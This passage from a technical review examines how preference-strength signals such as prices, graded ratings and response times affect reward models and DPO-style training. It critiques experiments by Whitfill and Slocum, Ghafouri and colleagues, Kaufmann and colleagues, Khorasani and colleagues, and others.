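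In one of several checks on their data, Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation and found that the combined prices formed a smooth distribution with one peak and thin tails. They take this as a sign that differences between annotators did not cause problems. However, the division gives every annotator the same spread, so the distribution could look smooth even if annotators valued improvements very differently. The thin tails also mean that annotators rarely gave prices far above their usual ones, although in the paper's own example a medical correction is worth 500 times as much as a minor improvement.

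Two examples show that the prices can make sense. An annotator priced a full answer to a question about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was only the text "#NAME?". The price was 0.13 for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family". But the first example is a weak test because "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the original response was probably lost.

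In the last check, Cardinal DPO's mean squared error on held-out prices was 56% lower than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors would be similar if the prices contained only noise. That does not follow, because mean squared error also depends on the size of a model's predictions. Suppose that every price is 1. A model that predicts a gap of zero for every pair has an error of 1, while a model that predicts gaps of +1.13 and −1.13 at random has an error of 2.28. The first error is 56% lower, although neither model has learned which response is better or by how much. The correlation between predicted gaps and prices would be a better test.

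The prices were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that hypothetical and real payments usually do not differ greatly. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the exaggeration if annotators doubled every price, but not if they exaggerated large prices more than small ones. The annotators also stated what an improvement was worth to them, while the theory concerns the developer's preferences. Someone who doesn't need medical advice might offer little for a correction that the developer considers essential.

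Some labels used a reference improvement worth 1 as the unit instead of money, and annotators valued the other improvements relative to it. Whitfill and Slocum combined both kinds of label to obtain a larger dataset. Only one person labelled each training pair. Several annotators labelled a small separate set and agreed about 67% of the time, but this figure does not measure how closely their prices matched.

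### Answers without a stable preference

All of these methods assume that the annotator has a preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often false, particularly for questions about values. They cite survey research that found people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and psychological research that found people construct preferences while answering. One such finding is preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher rating. Constructing preferences while answering may also partly explain the mismatches between ratings and rankings.

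Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which people gave scores on scales of up to 100 points. In PRISM, which contains people's ratings of conversations with language models, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical prompt and response differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these cases reflected no real preference and 32% reflected preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages describe only inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common such scores are in the whole dataset.

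In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases. The more consistent annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not random noise that averages out. However, part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

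Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks. They also consider whether a more detailed statistical model of noise could solve the problem, and argue that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a weak preference. A developer could exclude or downweight the former but still learn from the latter. They suggest telling the two apart by showing annotators a small set of repeated or reworded items.

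This problem may be worse for cardinal feedback. When an annotator without a preference makes a binary choice, it counts as one random vote in DPO. If the same annotator scores two responses 100 and 10, the answer counts as a very strong preference under a squared loss on the rating gap.

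## What happens when annotators use the scale differently

Two annotators with stable preferences can give different scores to a response they consider equally good. One may reserve 90 out of 100 for exceptional answers, while the other gives it to any answer without a mistake. Reward models usually learn from many annotators, so a loss that uses the size of a rating gap can treat a difference in scoring habits as a difference in preference strength.

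### Four distortions

Suppose the responses in one pair deserve scores of 50 and 30 on an ideal scale, and those in a second pair deserve 90 and 70, so both gaps are 20. How an annotator uses the scale can distort these scores in four ways.

| Distortion | Example | First pair | Second pair | Rating gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted starting point | Subtracts 10 from every score | 40 and 20 | 80 and 60 | 20 and 20 |
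| Stretched or compressed range | Halves every score | 25 and 15 | 45 and 35 | 10 and 10 |
| Uneven spacing | Squares every score and divides by 100 | 25 and 9 | 81 and 49 | 16 and 32 |
| Drift over time | Starts halving scores after the first pair | 50 and 30 | 45 and 35 | 20 and 10 |

Subtracting one score from the other removes the shift, because both scores lose the same 10 points, but it doesn't remove the other three distortions. The shift cancels only if it pushes neither score past the end of the scale. An annotator who adds 20 points would give the second pair 110 and 90, but a maximum of 100 reduces the gap from 20 to 10.

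Reducing the scores to a binary choice removes all four distortions in these examples, since the better response has the higher score in every row. This works whenever the annotator gives better responses higher scores and doesn't change scale between the two responses. Suppose instead that the annotator scores the weaker response in the first pair at 30, then becomes 25 points stricter before scoring the better one. The better response gets 25, so the weaker one is wrongly labelled as preferred.

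Drift can also change the preference itself. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that sustained stressful or distressing work could alter which responses annotators reward, and they propose an audit to test this. Binary labels would also record such a change. Suppose annotators choose a warmly worded response 60% of the time when rested and 80% of the time when strained. If half the labels come from each state, the overall rate is 70%, which gives a Bradley–Terry reward gap of 0.85, compared with 0.41 from rested annotators alone. More labels would average out changes that are independent between annotators, but not a change that shared working conditions cause in many of them at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address drift in general.

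### One annotator's 4 and another's 1

Suppose Carla and David label different pairs, and each of Carla's improvements matters as much to her as each of David's does to him. Carla reports gaps of 4 and David reports gaps of 1. Regression on these numbers gives Carla's improvements four times the reward of David's. If a model can't make every improvement, training would then favour making one of Carla's over making three of David's, although the second option does three times as much good. DPO doesn't use the numbers, so it would count every improvement equally, which is correct in this case.

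Dividing each annotator's gaps by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do with prices, can fix the problem. Suppose Carla's gaps are 2, 4 and 6, and David's are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Dividing by their standard deviations, 1.63 and 0.41, gives both annotators gaps of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.7, so their labels count equally.

But Carla and David might use the scale identically, and David's gaps might be smaller because the developer gave him pairs of more similar responses. Carla's improvements would then be worth four times as much as David's, and the division would erase that difference. The six numbers alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

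Developers can separate differences between annotators from differences between responses by assigning pairs at random, so that each annotator sees a similar mixture, or by giving some pairs to both annotators. If Carla and David report gaps of 4 and 1 for the same pair, the difference comes from them and not from the responses.

Even then, the developer doesn't know whether David uses smaller numbers for equally strong preferences or cares less about the quality of the response. Dividing by the standard deviation assumes that the spread of each person's preferences matters equally, which economists call an interpersonal comparison of utility. Leaving the numbers unchanged also makes such a comparison, because it assumes that one point means the same to everyone. If the numbers are prices, leaving them unchanged gives more influence to annotators who can afford to pay more. A developer may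 have good reasons to give everyone equal influence, but that is a judgement about fairness and can't be inferred from the ratings.

Normalisation doesn't correct uneven spacing, since dividing gaps of 16 and 32 by the same number leaves the second twice as large as the first. Subtracting the annotator's average gap before dividing can also do harm. Carla's gaps would become −2, 0 and 2, which reverses her weakest preference and turns her middle one into a tie. Normalisation also requires a record of who supplied each label, which available preference datasets don't reliably include, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

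### Useful scores on arbitrary scales

Keeping only the rankings can discard useful information, even when every annotator distorts the scale in an unknown way. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, including for distortions chosen by an adversary.

Their simplest setting has two items and two reviewers. Each reviewer scores one item, and a fair coin toss decides who gets which. A reviewer's scale can be any function that gives better items higher scores. Neither reviewer sees both items, so there are no rankings to use, and a method restricted to rankings can only guess, which makes it right half the time.

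Choosing the item with the higher score isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose item A has a quality of 0.8 and item B 0.3. A strict reviewer reports the quality exactly, and a generous one adds 1. The generous reviewer's item always gets the higher score, so this rule picks A only when the generous reviewer happens to receive it. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing for every possible pair of scales. Comparing average or median scores may still do no better than guessing, however many people score each item.

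Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that depends on the difference $t$ between the scores:

$$\frac{1+w(t)}{2},\qquad\text{for example with } w(t)=\frac{t}{1+t}.$$

The rule is close to a coin toss when the scores are almost equal, and it favours the higher score more heavily as the difference grows. Any strictly increasing $w$ with values in $[0, 1)$ works.

If the strict reviewer gets A in the example, the scores are 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. B leads by 0.5, so the rule picks A with probability 0.33. If the strict reviewer gets B, the scores are 1.8 for A and 0.3 for B. A leads by 1.5, and the rule picks A with probability 0.8. Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 57% of the time.

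The proof uses the fact that both reviewers would score A above B if they saw both. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the reviewers' scales, and let $a$ and $b$ be the qualities of A and B. A's lead is $f_1(a)-f_2(b)$ under one assignment and $f_2(a)-f_1(b)$ under the other. The two leads add up to

$$[f_1(a)-f_1(b)]+[f_2(a)-f_2(b)],$$

which is positive because each bracket is positive. So if the worse item leads under one assignment, the better item leads by more under the other. The rule relies more on larger leads, which gives it an advantage on average.

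This advantage can be tiny. If the generous reviewer adds 100 instead of 1, the rule is right about 50.002% of the time. The rule is also less accurate than always choosing the higher score when the reviewers share a scale. In a simulation with this $w$ and random qualities between 0 and 1, the rule made nearly a quarter fewer errors than guessing when both reviewers reported the true quality, but always choosing the higher score would have made none. When one reviewer added 1, the rule made 9% fewer errors than guessing, and always choosing the higher score would have been no better than guessing.

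The result matters less when one annotator sees both responses, as in most preference labelling. In Wang and Shah's model, that annotator's scores always put the two in the right order, so a randomised rule can't improve on them. Scores can still help to compare responses that different annotators judged. Suppose one annotator scores A above C and another scores B above C. Their choices don't show whether A is better than B, but the first annotator's score for A and the second's score for B provide some evidence. Wang and Shah prove that a method that uses such scores has a better chance of recovering the full ranking than any method that uses only the choices. The proof assumes that the developer assigns pairs to annotators at random and that every ranking is equally likely beforehand to be the true one. Many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, so no two responses to the same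 prompt are left uncompared.

The theorem also concerns only the order of the items. Since a reviewer's scale can be any increasing function, a given difference in quality can produce a rating gap of any size, so the theorem doesn't justify treating the gap as a measure of preference strength. Wang and Shah have careful work in mind, such as reviewing conference papers, and they note that in quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

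### Learning each annotator's scale

A developer who wants to keep the magnitudes has to estimate how each annotator uses the scale, often from few labels. A standard deviation estimated from ten normally distributed gaps is typically off by more than 20%. Wang and Shah cite the experience of John Langford, a programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was significantly harmful.

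Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, reduces this estimation error by combining each annotator's data with everyone else's. The method takes a trained reward model and fits a line for each annotator $j$, which predicts that person's rating from the model's reward $r$:

$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j\,r+\beta_j.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how widely the annotator spreads their scores, and $\beta_j$ describes where they start. The method then moves each estimated slope towards the population average $\bar\alpha$:

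$$\omega_j\,\alpha_j+(1-\omega_j)\,\bar\alpha,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across annotators, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. If $\tau^2$ is 4 and an annotator's six ratings give a $V_j$ of 12, their own slope gets a weight of 0.25. With 72 equally varied ratings, $V_j$ would fall to 1 and the weight would rise to 0.8. The method treats the starting points the same way.

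Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM. With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points out of 100. Fitting a separate line for each person reduced the error to 23.7, and moving those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% lower than with the single line. Group averages could not have replaced the individual estimates, because of six characteristics, including age, education and region, only gender was reliably related to either estimate, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in starting points.

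The improvement provides little evidence about training on rating gaps. Most of it came from correcting the starting points, which cancel when one score is subtracted from another. The reward model's accuracy at choosing the better of two responses stayed at 68.3% after the correction, because rescaling scores along a line with a positive slope preserves their order. The reward model was trained on binary choices, so differences in how annotators used the scale could not have distorted its training.

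Raj also reports a test with PPO, in which the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its reference model, while the corrected reward did not. However, changing the slope also changes the reward's weight relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the result doesn't show that better estimates of the annotators' scales caused the difference.

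A linear correction can fix a shift or a stretch in an annotator's scale, but not uneven spacing between grades. For graded labels, a more flexible option is to extend the ordered-range model by learning separate boundaries for each annotator. In the version that Khorasani and colleagues write out, all annotators share the same boundaries. With separate boundaries, "better" could start at a reward gap of 3 for a strict annotator and 1 for a lenient one, and every other boundary could also differ.

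This flexibility needs more data. Four grades have three boundaries, so 1,000 annotators would have 3,000 to estimate. As in David's case, an annotator who rarely marks a response "significantly better" may be strict or may have seen only close pairs. The reward model can help distinguish these explanations if other annotators labelled similar pairs. Khorasani and colleagues describe a related problem with prompts. If the spacing of the boundaries can vary freely from prompt to prompt, it can absorb differences in noise between prompts.

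### Limiting the influence of a large number

A developer who can't estimate each person's scale can choose a loss that limits how much one large rating gap affects training. At the start of training, when the reward gap is zero, regression pushes Carla's pair with a strength of 8 and David's with a strength of 2, so one of her labels balances four of his. With the ratings as margins in a DPO loss, the strengths are 0.98 and 0.73, and one of her labels balances only 1.3 of his.

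However, the bounded push doesn't correct for annotators using the scale differently. When both reward gaps reach 1, the push is 0.95 for Carla's pair and 0.5 for David's, so training still widens her gaps more than his.

### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses strength signals without relying on their size. A signal can be a grade or something annotators produce without extra effort, such as the time they take to choose. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some people are generally faster than others. ResponseRank therefore compares signals only within groups where they should have a similar meaning.

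The method, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, has four steps:

1. Group the comparisons, for instance by annotator, or by annotator and response length.
2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. With response times, the fastest choice goes first.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero to the bottom of each list.
4. Train the reward model so that its reward gaps reproduce the order of each list.

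The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which usually ranks responses, to rank comparisons. For a group of two, let $d_1$ be the reward gap on the pair with the stronger preference and $d_2$ the gap on the other. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}-\log\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$, from the imaginary comparison, and it makes the loss fall when the preferred response in each pair scores higher than the other. The second term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the weaker pair. A group with a single comparison has only that term, so developers can mix pairs that have a strength signal with pairs that don't.

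Suppose one annotator labels both the medical pair and the spelling pair, and the reward gap on each is 0.5. Bradley–Terry pushes both gaps up by 0.38. ResponseRank pushes the medical gap up by 0.62 and the spelling gap down by 0.01. These numbers would be the same whether the annotator reported strengths of 5 and 1 or 500 and 1.

ResponseRank uses only the order, so a shift, a stretch or uneven spacing doesn't affect it. It can also reduce the effect of drift if the developer groups comparisons by labelling session. But it makes an assumption similar to the one behind dividing by the standard deviation. Carla's gaps of 2, 4 and 6 get the same ranks as David's gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, even if David's pairs really were closer. The reward model can learn the difference only from similar pairs in other groups.

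Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices, where they knew the true reward gaps. In the simplest version, the simulated annotator always chose the better item and took $10/(1+d)$ seconds at a true gap of $d$. They split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's response times by a random number, as if the groups came from annotators of different speeds. A choice with a gap of 1 normally takes 5 seconds. An annotator twice as fast takes 2.5 seconds, which the original formula would convert into a gap of 3.

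They compared ResponseRank with Bradley–Terry and with a regression that used the correct formula but without the groups' speeds. They trained each model on 50 comparisons and averaged the results over 100 runs. The correlation is between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, regardless of which response was better.

| Method | Correlation, equal speeds | Correlation, different speeds | Correct choices, different speeds |
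|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.52 | 0.53 | 77.7% |
| Regression on response time | 0.70 | 0.23 | 64.2% |
| ResponseRank, all groups combined | 0.65 | 0.42 | 73.3% |
| ResponseRank, separate groups | 0.66 | 0.67 | 82.1% |

Regression recovered the gaps best when annotators were equally fast, but it did much worse than Bradley–Terry, which ignores response time, when their speeds differed. A strength signal can therefore produce a worse reward model than binary labels if annotators differ and the loss doesn't allow for it. The differences in speed were large, though, because Kaufmann and colleagues used a distribution in which the slowest of the five groups would often be about ten times slower than the fastest. Smaller differences would presumably do less harm. When the researchers simulated choices and response times with a noisier psychological model, ResponseRank's advantage over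 Bradley–Terry shrank to 0.56 against 0.50.

The results on human labels are weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MultiPref, in which four annotators judged each pair and marked their preference as slight or clear. For each pair, they used one annotator's choice as the label and tried several measures of preference strength. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of unfamiliar prompts, and averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data.

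| Training method | Grouped by annotator | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no strength signal | – | 52.6% |
| ResponseRank, random order | No | 47.7% |
| ResponseRank, response time | Yes | 47.2% |
| ResponseRank, slight or clear | Yes | 53.2% |
| ResponseRank, agreement among four annotators | No | 55.6% |

Response time was no more useful than a random order. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to grade and justify their choices. The stated grades gave a gain of 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had a different grade, so the method treated them as ordinary binary labels.

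Only agreement among annotators gave a clear improvement, and that version didn't group comparisons by annotator. The experiment therefore supports learning from the order of preference strengths, but the evidence that grouping corrects for differences between annotators comes from the simulations. With agreement as the signal, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed about 2.8 times as many annotations in total because each pair required four instead of one.

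### Whether strength labels predict agreement

Khorasani and colleagues tested the link between strength and agreement in the other direction, by asking whether some annotators' grades predict another annotator's choice. They used HelpSteer3, an Nvidia dataset in which several people grade each preference from 1 to 3. For each pair, they set aside one person's label and averaged the signed grades of the others. They kept the case only if there were at least two others and all of them preferred the same response.

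The remaining annotator made the same choice in 96.4% of 3,236 cases when the average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher. This difference in agreement was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3. In a larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 cases, the difference was 4.2 points.

The agreement rates are high partly because the researchers excluded every pair on which the other annotators disagreed, so the rates don't describe the whole dataset. Because agreement had already reached 100% for preferences of medium strength, the test couldn't detect any difference between medium and strong ones.

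Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, without claiming that the grades are equally spaced. The audit checks only whether the remaining annotator chose the same response, not whether they gave a similar grade. Annotators could stretch the scale or space it unevenly and still produce this pattern, as long as each gave higher grades to stronger preferences. The result therefore supports using only the order of the grades, as ResponseRank does.

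## Training experiments with and without preference strength

Strength labels can predict other annotators' choices without improving a language model that learns from them. The direct test is to train two models on the same pairs, one with the strengths and one without, and keep everything else the same. Few published experiments do this, because most also change the shape of the loss, how response length is handled or the number of pairs, any of which could explain a better result.

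### Choosing between two models

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments to compare DPO with Cardinal DPO, their method that trains on prices. The first used two models whose answers differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. Labellers chose the better answer to each prompt, stated how much the improvement was worth, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted one number, $\theta$, the share of the time that the trained model answers like Model 1 instead of Model 2. The reference model was an even mixture of the two. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to the model that the labeller preferred.

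With one adjustable number, we can work out what each method will do. If each model has one fixed answer to each prompt, the implicit reward gap between Model 1's answer and Model 2's is the same on all three prompts:

$$d=\beta\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

Suppose a labeller prefers Model 1's answer to a medical question and prices the improvement at 5, but prefers Model 2's answers to two other questions and prices those improvements at 1 each. The DPO loss counts one win for Model 1 and two for Model 2, so it is lowest at $d=\ln(1/2)=-0.69$, which favours Model 2. The Cardinal DPO loss is lowest when $d$ equals the average price, with Model 2's prices counted as negative. That average is $(5-1-1)/3=1$, which favours Model 1. In this experiment, DPO picks the model that wins on more prompts, while Cardinal DPO picks the one whose improvements have the higher total price.

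Cardinal DPO picked correctly in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%, a statistically significant difference. The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases, of which Cardinal DPO got 44 right and DPO 16. These add up to 60 because Whitfill and Slocum count both methods as correct when the labeller considers the models equally good, which must have happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, Cardinal DPO picked the preferred model 32 times and DPO 4 times.

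Cardinal DPO was still wrong in 39 of the 401 cases (about one in ten), where the total of the prices favoured a model that the labeller liked less. The prices may have contained errors, or people may not judge a model by adding up the value of its answers, although the theory assumes they do.

Cardinal DPO adds prices and replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, but its advantage here comes from the prices alone. IPO also uses a squared loss, with the same target of one half for every pair. In the example, its loss would be lowest at $(\frac12-\frac12-\frac12)/3=-\frac16$, which favours Model 2, as DPO does. If there are no ties among the labels, IPO and DPO always pick the same model here.

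This is good evidence that stated prices help predict which of two models a person prefers. It does not show whether a neural network can learn from prices on some prompts to make better trade-offs on others. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several ways of assigning the labelling tasks and expanded the one that looked promising, which can exaggerate an effect. Their standard errors treat the 401 cases as independent, although a small group of labellers supplied them.

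### Simulated and real prices

In their second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a real language model on simulated labels. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and scored each response with a reward model that they had fine-tuned on their own price data. Cardinal DPO used the difference between the two scores, and DPO used only which score was higher. Both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and made one pass through the data. The same reward model then scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

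Cardinal DPO improved on the starting model's average score by about 50% more than DPO did. On held-out pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate when the difference in reward was small, and Cardinal DPO was more accurate when it was medium or large. Cardinal DPO also scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that Cardinal DPO would still be better if prices were so expensive to collect that a developer could afford only a tenth as many labels, but these step counts suggest a seventh rather than a tenth. The same reward model also set the simulated prices and measured success, so Cardinal DPO trained on error-free values of the quantity it was tested on. The experiment therefore shows how much perfect magnitudes could help, and human prices would presumably help less.

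The third experiment repeated this training on the paper's 25,000 human price labels, then tested whether each model's implicit reward was higher for the response the annotator preferred.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, all equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Held-out pairs, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Held-out pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
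| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each difference from 1 to 10 and classified it as one of substance or style. Whitfill and Slocum argue that Cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall but does better on those that matter. The pattern in the table fits this explanation and their theory's prediction. The importance ratings are a useful check because they don't come from the annotators whose prices Cardinal DPO learned from.

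The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. Guessing would give 50% on the first row, so neither model had learned much about which responses people prefer. The two style scores are exactly what six and five correct answers out of nine would give, so if the category had only nine pairs, one pair accounts for the whole difference. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but the increase is 2.1 percentage points. On a test of 500 prompts, that would mean about 30 wins instead of 19, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. They report no significance tests for the second and third experiments.

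The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its reference. They repeated the experiment with two other values:

| $\beta$ | DPO, all equal | Cardinal DPO, all equal | DPO, weighted by price | Cardinal DPO, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 34.0% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 28.2% |

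Cardinal DPO has the higher price-weighted score in every row, which Whitfill and Slocum take as evidence that the result is robust. But at $\beta=0.25$ both methods are wrong on about two-thirds of the pairs, much worse than guessing, which suggests a problem with the training or the test. At $\beta=0.01$, Cardinal DPO gets 15 percentage points more pairs right even before weighting. This gain would be impressive, but it doesn't fit the explanation that prices only shift training towards important pairs.

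Cardinal DPO and DPO scored almost the same on tests with objectively correct answers. Cardinal DPO scored 33.7% on TruthfulQA against 33.3% for DPO, 56.4% against 56.7% on MMLU, and 30.6% against 30.5% on AGIEval. Whitfill and Slocum expected this because preference training mostly changes how a model uses knowledge it already has.

In both of these experiments, unlike the first, the change of loss could explain the difference. A squared loss might suit this model and this learning rate better even if the prices were useless. Separating the two effects would require a third model, trained with a squared loss and the same target for every pair, such as the average price. Shuffling the prices among the pairs would be a closer control, because the targets would vary as widely as the real ones but have no connection to the responses. If Cardinal DPO clearly beat both controls, the prices would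 be the likely reason.

### Adding ratings to choices

In a wider comparison, Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Zephyr, Llama and Mistral families, and measured how often each trained model beat its own starting model on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. They compared their methods with DPO, IPO and SimPO, which use only choices; distilled DPO, which uses only ratings; and RPO and MAPPO, two earlier methods that use both.

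Rating DPO and ML-RDPO, which both combine choices with ratings, performed best and second best on average across the three models. Rating DPO's performance also varied least across models. Rating DPO differs from DPO only in having a margin proportional to the rating gap, so its lead over DPO is more direct evidence for the value of ratings than Whitfill and Slocum's training experiments provide. Its lead over distilled DPO suggests that choices still help when ratings are available.

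The methods also include the kind of control missing from Whitfill and Slocum's study. IPO is the control for Rating IPO, which adds a share of the rating gap to IPO's constant target. Viano and colleagues make a weaker claim for Rating IPO because it did worse than Rating DPO on average, though it performed well in some experiments.

They also report that their methods cope with inaccurate ratings, consistent with their guarantees. This is plausible for Rating DPO, because a margin limits how much a wrong rating can affect the model.

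Rating DPO and ML-RDPO each have an extra setting that controls how much the ratings count. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each setting on Zephyr and used the best ones for Llama and Mistral. They say that tuning was fairly easy, but the extra setting makes the comparison with DPO less even. With a very small weight on the ratings, Rating DPO is almost the same as DPO, so a developer who can choose the weight after seeing some results should seldom do much worse than with DPO. The results on Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than those on Zephyr, because Viano and colleagues did not choose the values on those two models.

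The spread they report comes from one run on each of three models, so it shows how consistent a method is across models but not how much its result would vary between repeated training runs of the same model. Their argument for accurate ratings also relies on datasets such as UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied all the ratings. Human annotators would differ in how they use the rating scale, which could make the same margins less helpful.

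### What a margin adds by itself

Margins and weights have a longer history in reward models. According to Khorasani and colleagues, Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference project studied margin and weighted versions of the Bradley–Terry loss, then the corresponding versions of DPO. Khorasani and colleagues trained on human grades from that dataset and its successor, HelpSteer3. Their best method makes three changes to DPO: it adds margins based on preference strength, learns a scale for each prompt, and divides each response's log ratio by its length. They also trained some versions with fewer changes, so we can partly separate the effect of the margin from the other two.

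In the main experiments, they trained Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3. After removing ties, the dataset had 36,299 comparisons with grades of 1, 2 or 3. Each final model trained for 150 updates of 128 pairs, about half of the dataset. A reward model from the company Skywork then scored each model's responses and those of a model trained with DPO. The win rates below come from 800 prompts and count a tie as half a win. The last column gives the 8-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

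| Training method | Uses grades | Win rate against DPO, 1B | Win rate against DPO, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| Margins of 1, 2 and 3 | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25 | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% | 17.3% |
| Grades as probability labels (MMPO) | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| SimPO | No | 51.2% | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Margins and learned scale | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% | 17.0% |
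| Margins and length normalisation | Yes | – | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Margins, length normalisation and learned scale | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% | 21.6% |

The second row is the cleanest test of preference strength, because that method differs from DPO only in its margins. The margins made almost no difference to the smaller model. With them, the larger model won 54.8% of comparisons with DPO (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 58.2%). Its average reward was 0.32 higher than DPO's, but the interval for that difference included zero, and it did slightly worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. In a separate test, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 with the same margins had a win rate of 52.2% on 224 prompts (interval 45.8% to 58.7%).

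Margins alone therefore brought a modest gain in one setting and no clear gain in the others. How a loss uses the grades also matters. Margin-matching preference optimisation (MMPO), a method by Kim and colleagues, turns each grade into a probability that the first response is better. In this experiment, the three grades became about 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. The larger model did worse with MMPO than with DPO, with an interval of 42.4% to 49.2%, although both methods that used margins did at least as well as DPO on the same prompts.

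On this panel, adding length normalisation to the margins raised the larger model's win rate from 54.8% to 56.6%. Also adding the learned scale produced most of the improvement, raising the win rate to 65.3%. When Khorasani and colleagues compared these two versions directly, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time.

The grades may have contributed more than the first few points, because they also affect the learned scale through the margins. Khorasani and colleagues did not train a version with length normalisation and a learned scale but no margins at any stage. Comparison with such a version would show how much the grades contribute in total.

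SimPO, which uses length normalisation and a constant margin, is an imperfect substitute because it also lacks a reference model. It won 58.9% of comparisons with DPO, slightly more than the version with length normalisation and graded margins. But on AlpacaEval, SimPO scored 15.3% and the graded-margin version scored 17.8%. These results don't show a consistent benefit from replacing a constant margin with one based on preference strength.

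Khorasani and colleagues tested whether the win rate changes smoothly with the size of the margins, as we might expect if strengths help. They used HelpSteer2 and the whole-residual loss, which subtracts the margin before dividing by the prompt's scale. Halving the margins gave a win rate of 54.5%, the original margins gave 60.3%, and increasing them by half gave 54.2%. The win rate may peak near the original margins, but each estimate is uncertain by about six points either way. Changing only the learning rate and the length of training moved the same method's win rate between 50.0% and 60.3%. The original margins used the settings that scored highest in that test, which may have made them look better than the alternatives.

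The full method also takes more computation to train. For the larger model, the five pilot models used to learn the scale needed 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model. Khorasani and colleagues point out that the same pilots can serve several final models and are not needed after training. But they did not test whether DPO or SimPO would match the full method if a developer used the same computation to search for better settings.

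### Selecting pairs by their rating gap

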